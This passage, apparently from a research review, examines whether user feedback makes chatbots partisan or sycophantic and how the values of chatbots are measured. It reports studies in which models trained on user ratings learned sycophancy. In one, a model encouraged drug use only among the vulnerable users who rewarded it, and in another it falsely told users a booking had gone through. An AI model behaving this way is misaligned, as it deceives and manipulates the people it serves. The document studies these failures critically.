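Lighter training had much less effect. When the researchers trained for one pass through the data instead of two, and made each adjustment a third of the size, the copies differed on 3.1 percent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 percent for Mistral, and the implied political gap was a little over one point. The stronger training made Qwen's answers differ about 13 times as often but widened the political gap at most about fourfold, which suggests that much of the extra disagreement had little to do with politics. Nobody outside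 the companies can say whether commercial training is closer to the light version or the strong one.

The effect would matter more if feedback on one subject also changed a chatbot's answers on others. Ratings of answers about immigration, for example, might change what it tells people about tax. To test this, the researchers removed all questions on one subject from the training data, trained new pairs of copies, and asked them only about that subject. They did this for foreign policy, for government and the media, for economic policy and welfare, and for culture, identity and immigration.

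Qwen's copies still gave different answers on 39.8 percent of questions, or 33.7 percent when the instructions were worded differently. They kept from about two thirds to more than four fifths of the political gap, depending on the wording. Mistral's answers moved reliably in the expected direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies often disagreed, but which one gave the more Democratic answer varied with the subject and the wording. The foreign policy test had only eight usable questions, so it provides little evidence about any of the models.

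So feedback on some topics can shift a model's answers on others, but it didn't make these models' answers consistently partisan. Qwen, whose answers shifted the most, was by far the smallest of the three, and the models behind the leading chatbots are much larger than any of them.

### Pooling the feedback

A company could avoid the problem by *pooling*, which means training a model on the combined feedback of all groups of users, not just its own audience. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with an even smaller version of Qwen. They replaced more and more of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

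| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Full pooling also cut the political gap from 5.7 points to 0.9. The copies still disagreed occasionally because each received its own random draw of users. Full pooling is the study's closest substitute for the missing comparison between two copies trained on the same kind of feedback, and it suggests chance accounts for little of the original 31.9 percent. But the researchers ran each condition only once, so none of these figures is precise.

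The table also gives some idea of the effect of a less extreme audience. If the pooled users divide evenly between the parties, 50 percent pooling amounts to a 70/30 audience and 75 percent pooling to a 60/40 one, which are about the audiences the choice experiment would produce. On that assumption, realistic sorting would still make the copies disagree on 10 to 17 percent of these questions, with the same exaggerated unanimity within each party. Törnberg and colleagues had selected the questions for being divisive.

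More feedback from the same audience also increased the difference. The copies disagreed on 20.6 percent of the test questions with 10 synthetic users per question, 26.9 percent with 20, and 32.9 percent with 50. The added users asked the same questions and held no stronger opinions, so an audience can change a model more without becoming more extreme.

A company that has both kinds of user can easily pool their feedback, but xAI can't add feedback from Claude's users to Grok's unless Anthropic shares the data. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common tests and independent audits, but they admit that firms have good commercial reasons to refuse. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences the pooled feedback should represent.

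Separate models may not be worse. Andrew Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business in an interview that offering people a choice of models with different politics "lowers the stakes", because no company then seems to be dictating values to everyone. But he also worries that people would choose a model that only tells them what they already believe.

### Models trained on party labels

In the experiments so far, the models had no information about who was giving the feedback, so they could please a mostly Republican audience only by changing their answers for everybody. Commercial chatbots often have this information. Törnberg and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which half the feedback favoured each party and every example stated whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican.

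Mistral learned to answer Democrats and Republicans differently on 19 to 24 percent of new questions, with a gap in political margin of about 5 to 8 points. Qwen's answers differed on only 3 to 4 percent, and GPT-OSS's results depended on the wording of the instructions. Mistral had moved least when the audiences were separate, and Qwen most. The researchers trained each model only once here, so this pattern could easily be an accident, and it doesn't establish that a model's general position changes less because the model can tailor its answers.

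If chatbots really do personalise their answers, that would slow the spiral. Democrats and Republicans could both be content with the same chatbot, and neither group's feedback would have much effect on the answers the other receives. But the two groups would still get different answers, and the difference would be harder for anyone to see.

Training a model for one party can also affect how agreeable it is. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) adapted four small open models to various social groups and scored them on validation, one of its measures of sycophancy. With DPO, the version for Democrats scored 0.12 to 0.36 points higher than the version for Republicans in all four models. The Democratic version also scored higher when the models were given only instructions and no training, so the difference may come from assumptions about what Democrats like that were already in the models.

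### Five thousand users and four models

Even small differences between models could become large if users keep choosing among them and companies keep training on their feedback. Törnberg and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 users and four models, placed on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half the users are scattered around −0.4 and half around 0.4. The models start close to 0, at slightly different points. In each of 100 rounds, every user picks a model, with nearby models more likely to be picked. Each model then moves a little towards the average feedback from the users who picked it.

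The users' behaviour depends on α, which measures how strongly they respond to political distance. To find a realistic value, the researchers imagined two models, one a distance d to the left of centre and the other the same distance to the right. If g is the gap between the two parties in how often they choose the model on the left, then

α = atanh(g) / d

where atanh(g) is ½ ln[(1 + g)/(1 − g)]. The gap in the initial task was 10.3 points, so g is 0.103 and atanh(g) is ½ ln(1.103/0.897), or 0.1034. If d is 0.10, α is 0.1034/0.10 = 1.03.

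The experiment measured g, but d is an assumption about how far apart the models seem to users. If they seem only half as far apart, the same gap in choices means that users are twice as sensitive:

| Gap between the parties | α if d = 0.10 | α if d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points (initial task) | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 19.9 points (paid task) | 2.02 | 4.03 |

After each round, a model at position z whose users gave average feedback f moves to

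z + η(f − z) − λz

The constant η is how quickly the model learns from its audience, and λ is the strength of a pull back towards the centre. This pull represents whatever a company does to keep its model neutral. In the standard simulation η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. A model at 0.10 whose audience averages 0.16 moves to 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.06 − 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.102. If its audience averaged only 0.11, it would move back to 0.0995. With these values, a model drifts outward only if its audience's average is more than 1.2 times as far from the centre as the model is, which for this model means above 0.12.

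How far a model's audience is from the centre depends on α. While the models are still close together, average feedback is roughly 0.41 × α × z, where 0.41 is the users' average distance from the centre. Differences between the models therefore grow when 0.41α is greater than 1.2, or when α is about 2.9 or more. Only one of the four values in the table is that high, the one that combines the larger gap in choices with the smaller perceived distance. If learning is as slow as the lighter training implies, with η at about 0.018, α would have to be at least about 3.8 for differences to grow.

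The standard simulation uses an α of 4.0, and the models separate at that value. Which of them ends up on the right depends almost entirely on where they started, with a correlation of 0.974 between initial and final positions. If the program shuffles the feedback among the models before they learn from it, most of the separation disappears, even though users choose exactly as before. Pooling and a fivefold increase in the pull towards the centre also suppress the separation. If users tend to return to the last model they used, the separation grows, and this can push a borderline case over the threshold.

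Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that 4.0 is near the upper end of their range and that plausible values fall on both sides of the threshold. Their simulated users also choose based only on politics and habit, while real users care about price, speed and whether the code runs. The simulation shows that companies could end up with partisan chatbots without wanting them, but not that this is likely.

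### What real ratings have done

All the feedback in these experiments was synthetic. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paid 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate responses to prompts about gender. They then trained separate copies of seven models on the ratings of different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group. On emotional awareness, meaning how well a response recognises feelings, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

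So real ratings from different political groups can also produce different models. But this evidence concerns emotional awareness rather than political positions, such as views on immigration, and raters within each group often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, liberals reached 0.39 and conservatives 0.33 when judging whether responses were toxic. Feedback this mixed would influence a model less strongly than feedback from the united parties that Törnberg and colleagues invented.

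The clearest evidence from a product comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the heart emojis that people leave on Meta AI's answers. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. They used a million examples to build a scoring program to predict whether an answer would get one, and used its scores as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three models, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

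| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in the rate of hearts from users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

In this case, heart reactions from a small minority of users clearly changed what a model told a great many other people. Most visibly, its tone became "more positive and bubbly". The hearts had come disproportionately from people who were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. These users often left one as they said goodbye. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

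Han and colleagues did not report whether the model's politics changed as well. But the scoring program tended to mark down refusals, even appropriate ones, because people seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. That could affect political answers indirectly, for example if users dislike being told that a chatbot has no opinion on abortion.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is the best-known case of user feedback going wrong. The update reached all users by 25 April. A week later, OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

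User feedback also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some of its expert testers felt that it was slightly "off". None of the tests OpenAI required before a release checked for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, said in a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

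This case supports the idea that feedback makes a model more agreeable, but not that it shifts the model's politics. The model could have validated the anger of both someone furious about immigration and someone furious about landlords. The case is also limited evidence about the effect of ratings, because the update changed how the model used memory and recent data too. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

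### Why agreement may be easier to learn

A chatbot with a politically mixed audience can please both sides by agreeing with each, provided it can tell them apart. A shift left or right for everyone might please one group but displease the other. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a model that learned to tailor its answers to different users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

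In one set of conversations, users asked political questions in ways that revealed their own opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and by the end of training it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views. Because it matched its answer to the opinion revealed in each question, a user with the opposing view would have received the opposite answer.

In another set of conversations, feedback from a few users changed only what the model told people like them. Users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2 percent of them would reward it for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise such users from details of their character and encouraged them, while continuing to give everyone else sensible advice.

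Ordinary tests are bad at catching this. Standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after the training, and they showed no difference when 2 percent of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In a setting where the chatbot booked tickets with a faulty tool, it had learned to lie that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

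The simulated users were language models, mostly another copy of Llama, and their ratings rewarded behaviour that many real people would dislike. Williams and colleagues reply that a few such users would be enough for a model to learn the behaviour. This is reasonable for the therapy conversations, where they tested it. In the political conversations, they did not vary the share of users who reward agreement, so it is unclear how a model would behave if half its users gave a thumbs-up to a fair summary of both sides.

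### What company data could settle

The experiments don't show whether real feedback, in the amounts and with the safeguards that companies use, changes a chatbot's politics. The public evidence doesn't suggest rapid change. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. Much of Grok's change came from edits to its system prompt. But a quiz could miss a slow drift, and a company that noticed one might correct it without telling anybody.

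Meta could get a first answer with little effort by putting the 160 survey questions to its three models, which differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' hearts. This would show whether real feedback had shifted their political answers. The researchers should ask each question with no information about the user, then again as a Democrat and as a Republican. If giving hearts more weight changed only the answers to Democrats and Republicans, feedback would be making the model more agreeable. If it also changed the answers given with no information about the user, feedback would be changing what the model tells everyone.

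To link such a shift to an audience, a company would also have to find out who rates responses. Few companies ask users which political party they support, but a company could survey a random sample of users, with their permission, and compare those who rate responses with those who never do. It could then train several copies of a model on the feedback as it arrived and several on feedback reweighted to balance the parties, using multiple copies of each to see how much they differ by chance. The company would also need to publish how much weight it gave to user ratings, because even a strong effect would prove little if no product used that weight.

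Without any company's help, outsiders can study whether users would notice. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), most participants correctly perceived whether a fact-checking chatbot leaned left or right, but its designers had made it lean that way on purpose. The copies that Törnberg and colleagues trained differ much less obviously. They propose an experiment in which people choose between the two without labels. If Republicans did not prefer the copy trained on Republican feedback, the last step of the spiral would not occur, at least for differences of that size.

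## How the values of a chatbot in use can be identified

Researchers can tell whether feedback has shifted a chatbot's politics only by measuring them before and after. Their methods range from chatting with the program to labelling hundreds of thousands of its conversations, and two methods can produce opposite results for the same chatbot. Nearly all the methods measure the values a chatbot expresses. To find out whether the model holds a value, researchers have to examine its internal workings, as the Delft team did with its probe.

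### Interviewing chatbots

In August 2019 Platforma, a private Russian research centre, published what it called the first sociological survey of chatbots in Russia and possibly the world. To describe the bots' "value positions" and ideas about the future, its researchers held loosely structured interviews with Russian and foreign chatbots, including voice assistants, and had some of them talk to each other.

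Platforma's *О чем говорят роботы?* ("What do robots talk about?", 2019) reports that most of the bots described themselves as programs for helping people. Some said they wanted a human body, and nearly all said they wanted to go into space. English-speaking bots expressed distrust of Russia and disdain for Europe, where they said salaries were low. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, said it wanted a romance with a Russian space robot and was jealous of Apple's Siri. Politics rarely came up, and the bots mostly avoided questions about God and the soul.

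Defense One's *What Russian Chatbots Think About Us* took these conversations as a sign of "increasingly sophisticated and self aware machines". Platforma defined its subject more modestly, as the stereotypes that a neural network selects from all the information available to it when it responds to its audience. That is close to what *expressed values* means here. An interview can show that a bot can produce a certain answer, but not how often it does so or whether another interviewer would have heard the same thing. Alice's jealousy may be a joke that somebody at Yandex wrote. When two bots talk to each other, each reply also depends on the other bot's last one, so an argument between a "conservative" bot and a "modern" one may come from the pairing.

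Interviews are still useful at the start of an investigation because they turn up things that nobody would have put in a questionnaire, such as the complaints of Platforma's bots about people's rudeness. But comparing chatbots requires asking them the same questions.

### Questionnaires and forced answers

The Political Compass Test, one of the tests Rozado used, consists of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of those studies had pressed the models to pick one of the four answers.

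Röttger and colleagues first gave the test to ten models without pressing them to pick an answer. Three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, from Mistral, failed to pick an answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of these unusable responses. In 95 the model stressed that it could not have an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals. Giving both sides is a reasonable way to answer a political question, but the test doesn't offer that option.

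They then increased the pressure in steps, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 hardly ever picked an answer, while GPT-3.5 did so at least 80 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the threats began. Which models get a score therefore depends on how much pressure the researcher applies.

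Small changes in wording also changed the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one, where negative numbers mean left and libertarian, respectively. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. These two results are further apart than the test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so for 14.

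Finally, the researchers asked the two models to write texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed when writing freely. About two thirds of the changes that affected the economic score moved it to the right. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that the format itself has an effect. A model may tend to tick "agree" on a form and to argue against things in an essay, whatever the subject.

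Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend local claims over global ones. A researcher could say that in January 2024 GPT-3.5 mostly argued against a statement when asked for a blog post about it, but not that GPT-3.5 is left-wing.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the test, citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many different tests. The critics' own results partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings, although how far left they were varied. However, Rozado's tests were all questionnaires, so they may share the same fault, and the answers moved to the right in free writing. The defence is also limited, because the paper claims to measure only positions on the test, not political reasoning in general.

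Questionnaires are no easier to use with newer models. Brookings found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions in two political quizzes. Comparing quiz scores may therefore provide little information about the chatbots that are most careful about politics.

### Asking for a text instead of an opinion

Few users give a chatbot a questionnaire, but many ask it to write something. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measure what a model writes when nobody has asked for its view. They took 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from 1.77 million opening messages that real people had sent to chatbots, and removed the subject from each request. For example, one user's demand for a rude poem about Trump became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]", with the spelling mistake kept. Combining every issue with every request, in neutral, positive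 and negative versions, gives 2.49 million prompts.

Eight models were tested on about a quarter of the prompts. Another model sorted each response into one of six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. The sorting model often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

With neutral prompts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, took the same stance in at least half its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those 180, the stance was for or against. Hardly anyone would object to its consistently negative stance on domestic violence and the Holocaust, and it was nearly always balanced on the ethics of abortion. But it was consistently positive about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree.

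A default stance also makes a model harder to steer. The more positive GPT-4o-mini was about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative text when asked for one. Models often added unrequested counterarguments, which could annoy someone preparing one side of a debate. A questionnaire would never reveal this behavior.

The eight models behaved almost identically on most issues. They differed most on Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to China's political system than the others. On 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered the same questions on a website. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of these issues. They were more opposed to the death penalty than the Democrats, who were almost evenly split on it.

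These comparisons are rough. The voters had to answer yes or no, while a model could write a balanced text, and people who take online political quizzes may not be typical of their party. The wording of some issues also invites praise. Almost anyone would write a positive poem about "helping the homeless", including people who oppose government programmes for it.

A chatbot's praise may also reflect something other than politics. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, told chatbots what a user was planning to do and recorded whether they praised it. GPT-4o responded "That's great!" to a user who was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, but called campaigning for Donald Trump "a significant decision". The models' responses about news sources also seemed at first to show a bias against the right, but Peterson found that a source's trustworthiness explained their praise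 and criticism better than its ideology did.

### Six models before Sweden's election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted the method to the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 issues from three online voting guides, which show visitors the parties they agree with most, and added ten of their own. They combined the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions, again in neutral, positive and negative versions. They gave the resulting 24,717 prompts to each of six models, for a total of 148,302.

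The researchers gave each text between −2 (only against the proposal) and +2 (only in favour) and averaged the scores for each issue. The GPT model usually wrote balanced texts. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled each other. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
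| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Deport foreigners immediately even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

In the last column, the other five models on average supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, which is odd because few Swedes would want both. The models probably went along with whatever proposal the prompt stated. The researchers' example of a "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a student given that title in an exam would write in favour. No model was mostly negative about any of the 107 proposals when given the neutral version.

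The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a model favours. Differences between models are much better evidence, because every model received the same prompts. Grok was less supportive than the others of a third legal gender and more supportive of the repeal. Both differences are in the conservative direction, and agreeing with proposals more often can't explain them, because that would have raised Grok's support for both.

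Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) measured how far each of six models was from each political party on 97 issues from voting guides, then averaged the distances. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points. Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

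This result is weak evidence that the models are in "the middle". The voting guides gave every party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each issue. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so it would be one or two points from every party on each one and look closest to the party with the mildest positions. All the distances in the study are between 1.45 and 1.92, about what such a model would get. A model could get similar figures with moderate views, no views, or strong views that cancel out. On a third legal gender, for example, the five models other than Grok were on average on the side of the Left, Green and Centre parties, while the Social Democrats were completely opposed.

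Gemini 2.5 Flash classified all the texts, and the researchers have not yet finished checking its classifications against those of human readers. They also sent each prompt without any chat history. Bruinsma says they plan to investigate chat history next.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025, but the tests measure different things. Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

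OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT should not lean in any direction. The company tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. They stayed close to objective when the prompt was neutral or slightly slanted, and showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. The most common faults were stating a personal opinion, covering one side better than the other, and intensifying a user's already angry language. According to OpenAI's summary, which the Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces, GPT-5 was 30 percent less biased than earlier models.

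OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. If this is a share of all responses, including those about non-political topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, the share among political answers must be higher. A rate of 0.01 percent would still mean 100,000 such responses in every billion.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI's talk of objectivity misrepresents the company's aim. The title fairly describes part of OpenAI's bias test. Matching a user's anger is a kind of sycophancy, and a chatbot could stop doing it with everyone but still give the left's arguments more space than the right's. A single overall bias score would then improve even though the slant remained.

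Anthropic's test uses paired requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a four-day week and one for an essay against it. A grader checks whether the model puts equal effort into both, whether it mentions opposing views and how often it refuses. The test has 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* gives even-handedness scores of 94 and 95 percent for two Claude models, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4.

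Anthropic trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. So a high score suggests that the training achieved what Anthropic wanted, but it doesn't rule out slants that Anthropic wasn't looking for. A model could write two equally good essays on request and still favour one side whenever the user doesn't specify a side.

The main grader was also Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude's stricter grading seems right here, but the difference shows that a model's score depends partly on which company's model grades it.

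The results are less reassuring when people judge the answers. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, both Republicans and Democrats thought that popular models' answers on contentious topics leaned left. Because Democrats agreed, this is harder to dismiss as partisan suspicion.

Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots in 2026. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Ninety percent of answers about elections failed, but this figure combines bias with factual errors and poor choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. The 90 percent therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's scores, and it doesn't mean that most answers were biased.

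### Three verdicts on Grok

The Swedish data show how much the choice of method can matter, even for one chatbot and one issue. Of Grok's 77 responses to the neutral prompts about a third legal gender, 11 were only in favour, 1 was mostly in favour, 25 were neutral or ambivalent, 17 were mostly against and 20 were only against. The other 3 were refusals.

| Method | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
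| Forced choice between "for" and "against" | 12 texts in favour, 37 against | Opposed |
| Most common stance across writing tasks | Neutral, in 25 of 77 texts | No clear tendency |
| Requests to argue each side | Usually argues for whichever side the user asks for | Even-handed |

The forced-choice verdict is based on the assumption that Grok's answers to a questionnaire would divide in the same way as its one-sided texts. Röttger and colleagues found that this assumption is often wrong, but a questionnaire without a neutral option certainly couldn't record the neutrality of the 25 neutral texts. Bruinsma and colleagues counted a model as having a clear tendency only if at least half its texts fell into one category, and none of the categories for Grok's texts came close to half.

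The figures available for the third verdict are averages over all the issues. Grok complied with 93.2 percent of requests to write in favour of something and 97.0 percent of requests to write against it. If it did about as well on this issue, a test with paired requests would reveal few problems.

None of these verdicts is mistaken. The forced choice suggests what Grok might say to someone who insisted on an answer, and the paired requests show whether it will help a user who has already chosen a side. The full set of counts best describes what people get when they just ask for a text on the subject. They have about a one in three chance of getting a neutral text, and a one-sided text is three times as likely to oppose the idea as to support it.

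### The chatbot that researchers test

Bruinsma and colleagues collected their texts through an *API*, or programming interface, which lets software send prompts to a model directly. Most large studies do this because it is fast and cheap. When people use ChatGPT or Claude on a website, the company adds a system prompt, filters and other software, and may use a different version of the model.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompts both ways within seconds of each other, using a new chat every time with memory turned off. Averaged over nine tests, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher and were more consistent through the API.

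The gap was much larger on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than on the website. The test uses posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post has a second version that reverses who was at fault, so a model that sides with the writer both times is just being agreeable. On a test of social stereotypes, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse in ChatGPT, so someone who relied on the API results would have chosen the more biased model for ChatGPT.

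Adding the product's system prompt to the API request barely narrowed the gap when Wang and colleagues tried it with prompts that had been circulating publicly. The average gap fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points (these figures count differences in either direction, so they are larger than the 3.4). The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that the website and the API ran exactly the same model. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the New York Times' test of Grok, which combined the API with the system prompts that xAI had published.

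Whether a chatbot behaves worse on its website or through the API can depend on the model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond, through the API and on the ChatGPT website, to a user who is sliding into conspiracy theories or delusions. A language model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In half of them, research assistants copied every message into the website by hand. With GPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging the delusion, as the website version. The website version also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the website did worse.

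Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour when tested through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October under the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed.

Neither study measured political slant, and Kirgis and colleagues used few conversations, which their human graders agreed on only moderately. But both studies found differences in sycophancy, and sycophancy also affects political answers. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the product itself, as the Princeton team did by sending its election questions through real users' ChatGPT accounts.

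### What Claude expresses in real conversations

Even a test of the real product uses questions that researchers made up. A company can instead examine people's real conversations with its chatbot, and Anthropic has done this twice.

The first study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on judgment and not mainly on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude read the conversations and gave the researchers only short labels. A label could name a value that Claude stated openly or one that its advice implied. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

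The analysis of real conversations identified 3,307 different values. The most common was helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations, followed by professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Many others were tied to particular subjects. "Healthy boundaries" came up especially often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The main advantage of starting from real conversations is this breadth, since a questionnaire written in advance would be unlikely to include thousands of values.

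The study also found that Claude mostly supported the values that users expressed, and often repeated them. For example, when a user brought up authenticity, Claude tended to bring it up too. Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0 percent of conversations, or roughly 9,200 of the sample. In these conversations, users typically made requests that seemed to break Anthropic's rules, and Claude responded by expressing values such as preventing harm.

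In some of the other 97 percent of conversations, Claude did not agree with the user either. It mildly resisted, steered the user towards another way of seeing the problem, or had no values to respond to. The 3.0 percent also doesn't measure political independence, because refusing to help someone break the rules is different from disagreeing with them about tax.

Human reviewers judged that Claude's labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the labels rarely included values absent from the conversations, but weaker evidence that they included all the values that mattered. A reviewer who agrees that an answer expresses "clarity" may not ask what else a different reader would have seen in it. The labels may also omit assumptions built into the answers, because Claude produced both.

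### Four axes and what they leave out

Thousands of values are too many to compare one by one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* grouped them into 339 broader ones. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations, spread about evenly across three Claude models and the 20 languages that people use most with Claude. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation.

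A program then looked for values that tend to appear together. Answers that express warmth, for example, often express encouragement too, and less often rigour. That gives a line with warmth at one end and rigour at the other, and every conversation has a position on it. The researchers kept four of these lines, or axes:

- Deference or caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against risk.
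- Warmth or rigour: encouraging the user, or insisting on accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: admitting uncertainty, or delivering a polished result.

People use different models and languages for different things. If Arabic speakers asked for more personal advice, Claude would look warmer in Arabic even if it treated everyone alike. The researchers therefore adjusted for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. The adjustment depends on how accurately Claude labeled these, and it can't remove every difference between the people who choose one model and those who choose another.

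Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious of the three models, at 0.24 standard deviations from the average, and Sonnet 4.6 was the most deferential, at 0.14 in the other direction. If positions on the axis follow bell curves of similar width, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the two models did not differ. Users would probably not notice this in one conversation, though they might over many. The results match what users and Anthropic's staff had already said about these models.

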